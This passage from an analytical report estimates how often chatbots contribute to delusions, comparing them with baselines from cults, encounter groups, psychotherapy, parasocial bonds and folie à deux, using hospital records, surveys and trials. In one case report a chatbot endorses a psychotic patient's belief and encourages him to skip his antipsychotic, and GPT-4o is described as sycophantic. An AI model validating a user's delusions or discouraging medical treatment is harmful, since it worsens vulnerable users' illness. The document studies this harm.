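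Zimbardo and Hartley also found that 54% of the students had met at least one cult recruiter. The typical encounter was with a stranger on the street who wanted a donation, and only 43% of those students, or about 23% of the whole sample, thought the person was trying to recruit anyone. Of the students who had met a cult member, 45% would consider an invitation to a cult meeting, compared with 60% of those nobody had approached. Meeting a member may have satisfied their curiosity, or recruiters may have approached a different sort of student.

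Estimates of how many people have joined a cult depend heavily on which groups are counted. In a survey of San Francisco and Montreal by the sociologists Bird and Reimer, a fifth of adults had taken part in a para-religious movement, partly because the survey counted kung fu as one. More than 70% of these involvements were brief. Counting only groups that people often call cults reduces the share of adults to between a tenth and a quarter of the original figure.

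Lottick's survey of physicians clearly defined a cult as a harmful group, which makes his figure more useful for measuring harm. But he asked about families, and if each physician was thinking of five people, including himself, 2.2% of families would mean only about 0.4% of individuals. Fifteen years later, Lottick surveyed psychologists and found a share six times as high. Psychologists may be more likely to recognise a cult when a relative joins one, or those whose families had been involved with a cult may have been more likely to return the questionnaire.

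People may also answer wrongly. ICSA quotes the psychiatrist Louis West, who argued that most cult members either don't yet know that they are being exploited or are too ashamed or afraid to say so. If he is right, surveys of current members would undercount exploitation. Wrong answers can also make survey results too high. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a survey in which Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC for their opinion of several religious movements, one of which he had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved of it. Claiming to have heard of a group differs from claiming to have belonged to one, but even a few false claims of membership can greatly distort the result when real membership is rare. If 0.5% of people have been in a cult and another 0.5% say yes by mistake, the survey result will be double the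 real figure.

A reasonable estimate is that about 1% of Americans have ever been in a cult, though 0.5% or 2% would also fit the evidence. Nearly all the surveys date from before most people had internet access, so they can't reflect any online recruitment since then.

### Eighty-five thousand joiners a year

A lifetime figure is hard to compare with anything else, because the risk from chatbots is usually given for a year or less. Michael Langone, a psychologist at ICSA, made a rough conversion. He assumed that 2.5 million living Americans had been in a cultic group at some time, that they had joined over a period of 30 years, and that they stayed for six years on average:

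2,500,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 83,000 people joining each year

83,000 × 6 ≈ 500,000 members at any one time

Langone rounds the first result up to 85,000. The United States had about 260 million people in the mid-1990s, so that is about one person in 3,000 each year.

The 2.5 million is about 1% of that population, so it has all the weaknesses of the surveys. Halving it gives about 42,000 joiners a year, and doubling it gives about 167,000. The 30 years are a guess at how far back people's involvement goes. Using 40 years with the original 2.5 million gives 62,500 joiners a year. Across all combinations of these inputs, the answer could be anywhere from about 30,000 to 170,000 joiners a year.

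The calculation also assumes that everyone who has been in a cult joined it. At ICSA's 2014 conference, 21 of the 72 former members who answered a survey had been born or raised in their groups. If the same proportion held for all 2.5 million, only about 59,000 people a year would be joining. People who attend such conferences are not a random sample, but the adjustment is clearly large enough to matter. Counting repeat joining would raise the estimate. Barker describes seekers who move happily from one group to the next, and each of them could account for several joinings.

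The length of stay doesn't affect the number of joiners, but it strongly affects the number of members at any one time, and the evidence on it varies widely. Langone's figure of six years is close to the average of 6.7 years in his own survey of 308 former members from 101 groups. Langone (2005) compares that survey with an earlier one by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, whose 426 former members had stayed for an average of 2.7 years. Using their figure would cut the estimate of current members from 500,000 to about 225,000. *Do Prior Religious Beliefs Play A Role in Cult Susceptibility*, by Williams and Raghavan, found average stays of 12 to 17 years among people who had joined as adults, which would raise the estimate above a million.

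Most of the joiners Barker followed had left within two years. Hers is the only one of these figures that comes from following people from the day they attended a workshop. The others come from people who later identified themselves as former cult members, so they may miss people who left after a fortnight and never thought of themselves that way.

### From joining to harm

Nobody has a good figure for the share of joiners who come to harm. Clinicians and sociologists disagree even about whether joining is harmful on average. Richardson reviewed studies of personality in new religious groups and concluded that life in them is often therapeutic. Other researchers he cites found less neurotic distress and less illegal drug use among members, and Galanter described a general "relief effect" from belonging.

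Langone reviewed much of the same evidence in Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996) and came to a darker conclusion. Members tend to score in the normal range on personality tests, and joining may well reduce distress. But at least 90% eventually leave, often against strong pressure to stay, and those who leave are considerably distressed. To explain why people would leave a group that had made them happier and then feel worse than ever, Langone proposes that members cope with abusive demands by dissociating, or shutting part of their experience out of awareness, so they look well on a test while the abuse continues.

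Langone's argument has some merit, since questionnaires are unreliable when members fill them in while a leader watches. But the members who felt better may not be the same people who left in distress. Some of that distress may also come from leaving itself, since leaving any close community, even a harmless one, can mean losing friends, a home and a purpose at once. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the same people before they joined, while they belonged and after they left, and compare them with similar people who never joined.

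Results from samples of former members also depend on how researchers found them. Barker noted in a 1986 review that people who had been through deprogramming gave much harsher accounts of their groups than people who had left on their own. In the survey by Conway and colleagues, about 70% had been deprogrammed and 44% came from the Unification Church. In Langone's, the shares were 13% and 5%, even though both surveys reached people through similar networks of personal contacts, only a few years apart. Langone believes that because many early cases came from the Unification Church, parents and therapists saw brainwashing in cults generally, and that their views became more nuanced as former members of other groups came forward.

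The way a person leaves a group also affects how he later describes it. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, points out that someone who leaves on bad terms, or returns to friends who already disapprove of the group, will tend to remember the worst of it. Such accounts can still be true, but the share of former members who report abuse is a poor guide to the share of all joiners who suffered it.

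Harms that researchers can count without asking people how they feel are more useful. In Langone's survey, 43% of former members had been students when they joined, and 38% of those students dropped out afterwards, which is about one in six of the whole sample. Some would presumably have dropped out anyway, and others may have gone back, but researchers could measure dropout in the same way among heavy users of a chatbot.

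Deaths can also be counted, and a few disasters account for a large share of them. At Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder, nearly 300 of them under 17. That is about one death for every 2,800 of Langone's 2.5 million people who had ever been in a cult. The rate would be far lower in most years. Barker adds that Jones's group differed in important ways from other new religions, so the risk should not be spread evenly across them. An average of cult harm therefore combines many people who lost some months or some savings with a few who died.

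Uncertainty about how many people join multiplies the uncertainty about how many of them are harmed. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of joiners are seriously harmed if Richardson is right and 50% if the clinicians are. With 30,000 to 170,000 people joining each year in the United States, between 1,500 and 85,000 of them would be seriously harmed. Most of that range comes from not knowing what happens to people after they join, which membership surveys can't measure.

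### Self-help, group training and therapy

Some cults present themselves as self-help. Williams and Raghavan found that psychological and self-help groups were the second most common type of cult in their sample, after Christian ones, accounting for 12 of about 115 people (10.4%). One participant, who had joined a group led by two counsellors, reported being traumatised by false diagnoses and unethical treatment. The counsellors drew people in with flattery, affection and free sessions. The study's participants were volunteers, and about 70% were women. The 10.4% does not measure what share of self-help groups are cults, or what share of people who try self-help are harmed.

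To estimate how often groups harm their members, researchers have to start with everyone who takes part. *Encounter Groups* (Lieberman, Yalom and Miles, 1973) did this for a type of intense group session, popular at the time, in which strangers expressed their feelings and confronted one another. Just over 200 Stanford students joined 18 groups, each of which met for about 30 hours. The researchers classed 16 students, or about 8%, as "casualties", meaning that the group had caused them lasting psychological harm. Most of the leaders had little idea who had been hurt, and the other members were much better at identifying them. The riskiest leaders were charismatic and aggressive, and pushed people to reveal themselves.

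This is probably the most useful harm rate in the literature for comparison with AI, because it has a clear denominator and the researchers followed up months later. Its weakness is that they relied on interviews to decide whether the group had caused the harm, and some of any 200 students would get worse over most of a year anyway. Encounter groups were also unusually confrontational, so 8% is likely too high for a weekly support meeting.

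Commercial courses seem to have less effect, good or bad. Large-group awareness trainings put a hundred or more people in a hotel ballroom for several long days of lectures, exercises and public confession. *Psychosocial Effects of Participation in a Large Group Awareness Training* (Fisher, Silver and colleagues, 1989) followed people who took one such course, the Forum, and compared them with similar people who did not. It found almost no lasting effect, positive or negative, which fits poorly with both the promises of the company that ran the Forum and the fears of its critics. However, that company commissioned the study, and an average can hide a few people who were badly hurt.

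Self-help books reach far more people than any course, but few trials have tested whether they cause harm. Some of their standard advice can backfire, at least briefly. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive Self-Statements*, asked people to repeat to themselves that they were lovable. People with high self-esteem felt slightly better, while those with low self-esteem felt worse than similar people who had not repeated the phrase. A drop in mood in a laboratory is much less serious than a psychiatric admission, but people with low self-esteem are also the most likely to seek out this kind of advice.

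Psychotherapy has better data, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2016) surveyed more than 14,000 patients in England and Wales, and about 5% reported lasting bad effects. Therapy may not have caused all of these, since some patients might have got worse without it. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues, 2018) looked at trials that recorded how many patients got worse with and without treatment. Typically, about 4% got worse in therapy and about 11% in the comparison groups, so therapy prevented more deterioration than it caused.

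If those trials had left out the untreated patients, the 4% would have looked like harm done by therapists. None of the cult surveys has this kind of comparison group, and the encounter-group figure depends on the researchers' judgment of what caused the harm. The human baseline is therefore itself mostly a count of people who came to harm while in a group, some of whom would have come to harm anyway.

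## Attachment to media figures and delusions shared between people

Cults and training courses mostly work on people in groups, but most people talk to a chatbot alone. In that respect, chatbot use is closer to two older phenomena, a fan's one-sided bond with a media figure and a delusion that spreads from one person to another in the same household. Bonds with media figures are very common and mostly harmless, while shared delusions are rare and serious.

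### Friends who cannot answer

In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television hosts talked to their audiences as if to friends, and how audiences came to feel they knew the hosts. They called this parasocial interaction. Their most extreme example was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which a woman spoke tenderly to an imagined lonely man. Thousands of listeners wrote to her proposing marriage.

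Researchers measure attachment to media figures with questionnaires. A widely used one from 1985 includes a question about whether viewers miss a favourite newscaster who is ill or on holiday. Researchers have not agreed on a score that separates an ordinary fan from someone in trouble, so nobody has a firm figure for how common intense attachment is. Psychologists who study "celebrity worship" usually find its most extreme form in a few per cent of their samples or less, and many of those samples consist of students.

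Most people seem to benefit from these bonds. *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated these relationships as better than casual acquaintances at meeting emotional needs, but worse than close friends and family. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) pooled 17 studies and found that people with stronger bonds reported more well-being and similar benefits (a correlation of 0.38), but also more problems, such as distress and compulsive use of social media (0.24). Even if the link with problems were entirely causal, the strength of the bond would explain only about 6% of the variation in them (0.24 squared).

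The link may not be causal, because 14 of the 17 studies questioned people only once. Compulsive use could cause the bond, since a teenager who can't stop watching YouTube will get to know its presenters better. Unhappiness at school could also cause both. Only one study was a randomised experiment, and it measured envy.

Evidence is mixed on whether lonely people turn to media figures for company. According to *Feeling better*, several researchers found no correlation between loneliness and bonds with media figures, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Tukachinsky and colleagues found that these bonds were strongly linked to people's immediate social needs but not to loneliness in general. Someone who misses company one evening may put on a favourite programme without being a lonely person. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* links loneliness to stronger bonds indirectly,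 through heavier social media use and lower life satisfaction.

### What a reply adds

A chatbot answers every message, whereas an influencer may answer only an occasional comment. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared talking to a companion chatbot with talking to another person and watching YouTube videos. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, while watching videos did not reduce it. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief. In a further week-long experiment, loneliness fell most on the first day.

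Getting a reply affects people in a way that watching someone on a screen doesn't, at least for a while. Longer trials have found smaller and less consistent effects, partly because they don't all compare chatbots with the same thing.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so the holidays or the season could account for either change.

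The differences between the randomised groups were small. Among people who spent the same time on ChatGPT, those with the engaging voice were less dependent on it than those with text, by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. Even these comparisons do not rest purely on random assignment, because the analysis adjusted for time spent, which the engaging voice itself increased (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text).

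In the trial's most worrying result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and although Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial loneliness, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The average participant also used it for only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

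Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a group without a chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. For ten minutes a day over three weeks, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their social health scores showed no such pattern. Some participants attributed mental states even to the word games.

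UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, they texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot eased bad moods but did no more for loneliness than the journal. The comparison may favor texting a student, because the paired students had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out. Purpose-built apps may do better than this chatbot. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over the semester among students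 who used a well-being app than among students without it.

None of these trials found that companion chatbots made people lonelier than a control group, but the evidence on dependence is less reassuring. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by set amounts. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but users of the warm versions had grown sadder about conversations ending.

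Attachment rose while enjoyment fell for 23% of participants, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. But they detected no benefit or harm to mental health from a month of warmth.

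Sadness at losing a chatbot is not necessarily a harm. It rose mainly in the last week, when people knew that their daily conversations were about to end. Television viewers have similar feelings. In *When Good Friends Say Goodbye* (2006), Eyal and Cohen found that the students most attached to a character in *Friends* were the most upset when the series ended. Kirk and colleagues also compared chatbots only with other chatbots, so their figures measure how much warmth matters, but not how much more attached people become to a chatbot than to an actor.

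Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing the counterfactual in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. This group also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the trial they were still less lonely, although their mood and general well-being had not changed.

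Most of these users wanted help with tasks rather than company. Without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. This suggests that a chatbot can replace some human contact even when the user has no bond with it. Fans' attachment to presenters would give little reason to expect this. The effect is uncertain, though, because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, and participants knew which group they were in. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users, for whom the effect could be larger.

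### Madness for two

*Folie à deux*, or "madness for two", is a delusion shared by two people who are close to each other. The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret coined the term in 1877. *Folie a Deux* summarises their account, in which a more active and intelligent person imposes a delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion draws on hopes and fears they share. Psychiatrists call the person who first had the delusion the primary and the person who adopts it the secondary.

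In 1942 the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick distinguished four forms of shared delusion, which differ mainly in how much the secondary's illness depends on the primary. In the imposed form, the secondary was not psychotic before and tends to recover once the two are apart. In the communicated form, the secondary resists for a time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after they are separated. In the induced form, the secondary was already psychotic and adds the primary's delusions to their own. In the simultaneous form, two predisposed people fall ill together, and neither is clearly the source of the other's delusions. Long before chatbots existed, then, psychiatrists were trying to separate new harm from harm that would have happened anyway.

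Nobody knows how common shared delusions are. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* cites estimates of 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, which is high for a condition thought to be rare. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, searched for every case published between 1993 and 2005 and found only 64. That number is far too low, because doctors publish few of the cases they see and may never meet a person who has adopted someone else's delusion but stays at home. But the admission figures probably come from unusual hospitals or loose definitions.

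Arnone and colleagues analysed 42 of the 64 cases in detail. All but one of the pairs were close relatives or couples, and 27 were socially isolated. Where the reports gave a figure, the secondary had been exposed to the primary's psychosis for about six years on average. Ms. A, by contrast, became delusional after a night or two of intensive conversation with ChatGPT. A chatbot may induce delusions faster than a relative does, or her lack of sleep and her stimulant may have contributed heavily to her delusions.

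Twelve of the 42 secondaries had a psychiatric diagnosis of their own. Arnone and colleagues suggest that some secondaries would have become ill anyway, and that living with the primary affected only when they became ill. Six of the twelve had schizophrenia and two had bipolar disorder, the illnesses most likely to cause delusions on their own. These eight people made up 19% of all the secondaries. In an earlier review of cases from 1942 to 1993, 89% of secondaries with a recorded diagnosis had some other condition, but these conditions included depression, dementia and intellectual disability, which may make people easier to persuade without giving them delusions. The share who would have become delusional anyway could therefore be much lower than 89%.

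The traditional treatment for shared delusions is to separate the pair. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* describes two women who were equally ill when they reached hospital. Doctors moved them to different units and gave both antipsychotics. The secondary, the sister who had adopted the other's delusions, improved markedly, while the primary improved only slowly. Since both took medication, this suggests that separation helped the secondary, although her illness may also have been milder.

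Doctors relied on separation alone for only eight of the 42 secondaries in Arnone and colleagues' review, although Astral Codex Ten describes it as usually enough for a cure. Separation alone might also have cured the others, since a doctor with a delusional patient on the ward has good reason to prescribe an antipsychotic without waiting to see whether separation works.

### From the air loom to the internet

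Patients also have delusions about machines. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem hospital, described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling him with an "air loom" powered by magnetised gases. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who believed their enemies used an "influencing machine" to show them pictures, as a magic lantern or cinema projector would.

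Later patients had delusions about radio and television. Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) studied records of schizophrenia patients at a Ljubljana hospital from 1881 to 2000 and found that delusions of being controlled through technology became more common after radio and television spread in Slovenia. Joel and Ian Gold (2012) described patients who believed they were the unwitting stars of a reality show, like the hero of the film *The Truman Show*. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts that after the internet arrived, patients began to report that websites, satellites and messaging apps were manipulating them.

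Psychiatrists should therefore expect many delusions about AI even if AI causes none of them, including some in patients who have never used it. The Ljubljana patients all had schizophrenia, so the study shows that the content of their delusions changed, but not that radio made more people ill. If AI were only the latest theme, delusions about older technology should become rarer as delusions about AI spread. But this history can't rule out that AI has a larger effect than radio did, because a chatbot, unlike a radio, can agree with a user's delusion.

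### How far the analogy goes

A chatbot answers, adapts to the person and can become almost their only company, as the other person in a folie à deux often does. This is why Dohnány and colleagues, who simulated paranoid conversations between language models, called the danger a "technological folie à deux". The comparison is weakest on who starts the delusion. In the classic form, an ill person imposes a delusion on someone healthier. A chatbot has no belief of its own to impose, and Ms. A, not ChatGPT, came up with the idea that her brother had left a digital version of himself.

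Users like Ms. A may therefore have more in common with the primary, and the chatbot with a relative who goes along with everything. This makes folie à deux harder to use as a baseline, because its literature is mostly about what happens to the secondary. A primary with schizophrenia would be ill even if no relative shared the delusion. For estimating a chatbot's added harm, it would be more useful to know how much a relative's belief worsens the primary's illness, but the case reports hardly measure this. Astral Codex Ten proposes that the two roles merge in a feedback loop like the one Dohnány and colleagues describe, so that even a user who began with only a faint suspicion could end up deluded.

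A user can also open a new chat, where the chatbot starts without the delusion and may well contradict it, unless a memory feature carries over the old conversation. A woman who doubts her husband's delusion can't consult a version of him that has never heard of it. The option of starting a new chat should make chatbot delusions easier to escape, but only for users who want a second opinion, since those looking for agreement can keep opening new chats until they get it.

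*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began to spend several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic. His doctors drew on the use of separation to treat shared delusions, and agreed a plan with him to delete the chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short, supervised tasks. They also replaced his daily pills with long-acting injections, and he joined a support group that met in person.

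Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions. His doctors had changed several things at once, but his recovery closely followed his acceptance of the injections, so Noah may have done much of the harm through the missed doses. A relative who distrusted psychiatry could have done the same damage. Doctors can delete Noah's memory, which they can't do with a relative, but Noah can also come back on any phone at any hour.

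Recovery after separation from a chatbot could help show which patients it made ill. People whose delusions depend on the chatbot should improve when they stop using it, even without medication, while people with an independent illness should mostly stay ill. Ms. A's recovery can't test this because she took antipsychotics in hospital.

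## Counting delusions linked to chatbots

Cases like Ms. A's show that a chatbot can become part of a delusion, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tried to estimate the frequency from hospital records, surveys and chat logs. Their results range from fewer than one person in 100,000 a year to almost a third of the young people in one group, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

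### Two searches of hospital records

The larger search covered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where Zachary Bergson and colleagues (2026) looked for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" in the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. An early version of their paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that 73 patients remained after the team excluded notes unrelated to AI and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 of the 73 had "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had used AI in ways that seemed neutral. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't show that they had used it.

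The 28 cases make up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients, or one in 7,700. At that rate, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would have about a one in 15 chance of treating even one case. That helps explain why John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the wave of patients he expected never came. But the 215,712 include everyone treated for anxiety or depression. If, for illustration, one in 20 of them had a psychotic illness, the rate among those patients would be one in 385.

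The raters also sorted the 28 cases by the role AI played, using the same four categories as Torous and his co-authors. Psychiatric News reports that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%) and was the object of the delusion in six (21%). That leaves four for the other two categories, catalyst and co-author. The six "object" cases probably add no harm, the 18 "amplifier" cases add only some severity, and at most four patients look like new cases. However, nobody has validated this rating system clinically, and the raters had only doctors' notes. A doctor who meets a patient in crisis may not know whether the heavy chatbot use began before the symptoms.

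Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis turn to chatbots because "they are hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The difference could also arise partly because doctors usually take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years, so they may be more likely to find out and record that a new patient uses ChatGPT.

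In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and that the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions got worse in 11 of the 38. In six others the harm involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and five used chatbots to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

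The 11 patients with worse delusions amount to one in 4,900, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate given how much the two health systems differ. Counting all 38 as delusions would more than triple the count.

### What doctors don't write down

Both searches must have missed many cases, and Østergaard calls the recorded ones "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The Danish doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and they mentioned one in the notes of only 0.23% of patients. If just a tenth of the 54,000 patients had used a chatbot, the notes would have left out 42 of every 43 users. The search terms would also have missed a patient whose doctor wrote "Gemini" or "Replika", and neither search could find people who never saw a psychiatrist.

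Scaling up to correct for this would give too high a number, because doctors are almost certainly more likely to mention harmful use than harmless use. Chatbots seemed to have harmed 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mention one, and 30% of 5,400 users would be about 1,600 people. But at Vanderbilt, doctors recorded neutral use by only 17 patients with psychosis in more than three years. Many more must have asked a chatbot for a recipe or help with a letter, but their doctors had no reason to write it down.

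The Vanderbilt count is also uncertain because 28 AI-themed cases have no recorded chatbot use. Some of those patients may have used chatbots but never been asked about it. If all of them did, and the chatbot contributed each time, the count would double to 56.

A chart search therefore gives a minimum number of AI-linked delusions. Some or all of the recorded patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, so that number isn't a minimum for the harm AI adds. Petrova notes that the Danish researchers acknowledge this about their own cases.

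### The rise after GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Ms. A was using before her first admission. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was known for sycophancy, so the timing makes it look as if the model contributed to these cases.

The period after the release made up about 57% of the study. If cases had arrived at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in that period (28 × 0.57), and the probability of 24 or more would have been about 1 in 800. Recorded cases clearly became more frequent, but an increase was likely anyway because far more people were using chatbots by the end of the study. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, just before the study period began, and had 700 million users by July 2025, according to *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations,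 and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026).

If chatbot use among Vanderbilt's patients grew in a straight line from zero, the first 43% of the study period would contain only about 18% of all the use (0.43 × 0.43), and the other 82% would come after GPT-4o's release. About 23 of the 28 cases should then fall in the later period if the risk per user stayed the same, and about 25 if GPT-4o doubled it. The actual number was 24, so we can't tell from the dates whether GPT-4o doubled the risk or left it unchanged.

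Doctors' growing awareness makes the dates even less informative. Doctors had little reason to ask psychotic patients about ChatGPT in 2023, but by late 2025 they had read about "AI psychosis" in the newspapers. The Danish researchers also saw a clear increase over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more alert to the technology. The Vanderbilt records also don't consistently identify the product. The researchers found only 54% of the AI psychosis cases through the word "ChatGPT", and a note that mentions only "AI" could refer to any chatbot. To find out whether GPT-4o raised the risk, researchers would need to know how many patients were using it, and doctors would have had to ask about it in the same way throughout.

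### Asking people about their friends

Friends and relatives notice some delusions that never reach a hospital. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to take a survey without telling them what it was about, and 4,156 did. He asked whether anyone close to them, meaning themselves, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and between them they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends:

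4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,100

He rounded this to one in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high.

Alexander tested the method on two figures he could look up by asking respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, against true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that 150 is a reasonable number of contacts to assume. It is weaker evidence that the method works for delusions, because people know whether a friend is called Michael, but a friend can hide a delusion or seem to have one when they don't.

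When true cases are rare, even a low rate of false reports can badly distort the count. Only about 70 respondents said yes, so if 1% of the whole sample, or about 42 people, had mistaken a friend's odd enthusiasm for psychosis, more than half of the yes answers would be wrong. Alexander read the answers and found that a third of the 66 descriptions clear enough to classify fell short of psychosis. Six didn't seem psychotic at all, and another 16 were about people who had taken up strange ideas, such as a belief that their chatbot had "awoken", but otherwise carried on much as before.

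Of the rest, 19 people already had a psychotic illness, 19 had some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories, and six seemed to have become fully psychotic with no known warning. Alexander based his strict rate of one in 100,000 a year on those six, a tenth of the 60 cases he kept. With so few cases, chance could easily have produced two or 13 instead, so the strict rate might be from about one in 40,000 to one in 220,000.

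The loose rate is closer than the strict rate to the risk h in the working formula, which includes coincidental cases. The strict rate is a flawed estimate of the harm AI adds because it leaves out anyone with a previous illness or risk factor whom a chatbot made worse. It also includes people who might have become psychotic that year anyway, and may include some whose friends did not know about their earlier symptoms.

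The Danish records give a much lower figure than either. The psychiatric service serves about 1.4 million people, so 11 cases in just under three years is one resident in 360,000 a year. Part of the gap exists because the Danish search began before ChatGPT existed, and because few of the people whose friends thought they were acting strangely would have seen a psychiatrist and mentioned a chatbot. Alexander's readers, and probably their friends, also use AI more than most people. But some of the gap must come from blog readers and psychiatrists having different standards for what counts as a delusion.

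Looser questions produce much larger numbers. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, and a standard questionnaire put 28% of them at elevated risk of psychosis. Between 13% and 31% of this group agreed with each of a series of statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as using it in ways that reinforced paranoid or grandiose beliefs. That is at least roughly 4% to 9% of all the young chatbot users, even if nobody else in the sample agreed, and hundreds of times the rate in hospital records. Very few of them can have been psychotic. A questionnaire that puts more than a quarter of young adults at elevated risk can help clinicians decide whom to examine further, but it can't show how many people are ill.

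Therapists also report more cases than appear in the records. Scientific American describes a survey in which 15% of psychologists, apparently among those whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship, had seen patients develop delusional thinking associated with it. The share of patients must be far smaller. If each psychologist had treated 100 people and each of the 15% had seen one case, the rate would be one patient in 670, still more than ten times the Vanderbilt rate. Psychologists may use the word "delusional" more freely than the Vanderbilt raters did, but they are also more likely to hear about a chatbot because they spend hours listening to patients talk about their daily lives.

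### Users, conversations and messages

AI companies have the conversations, so they don't need to rely on anyone's memory. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

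OpenAI's count includes anyone who mentions hearing voices or stays up all night sending manic messages, whatever caused the episode, so it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. It may also miss people who are calmly convinced of something false, because OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania. Someone who has spent a month developing a worthless theory of physics with ChatGPT's encouragement might therefore not be counted.

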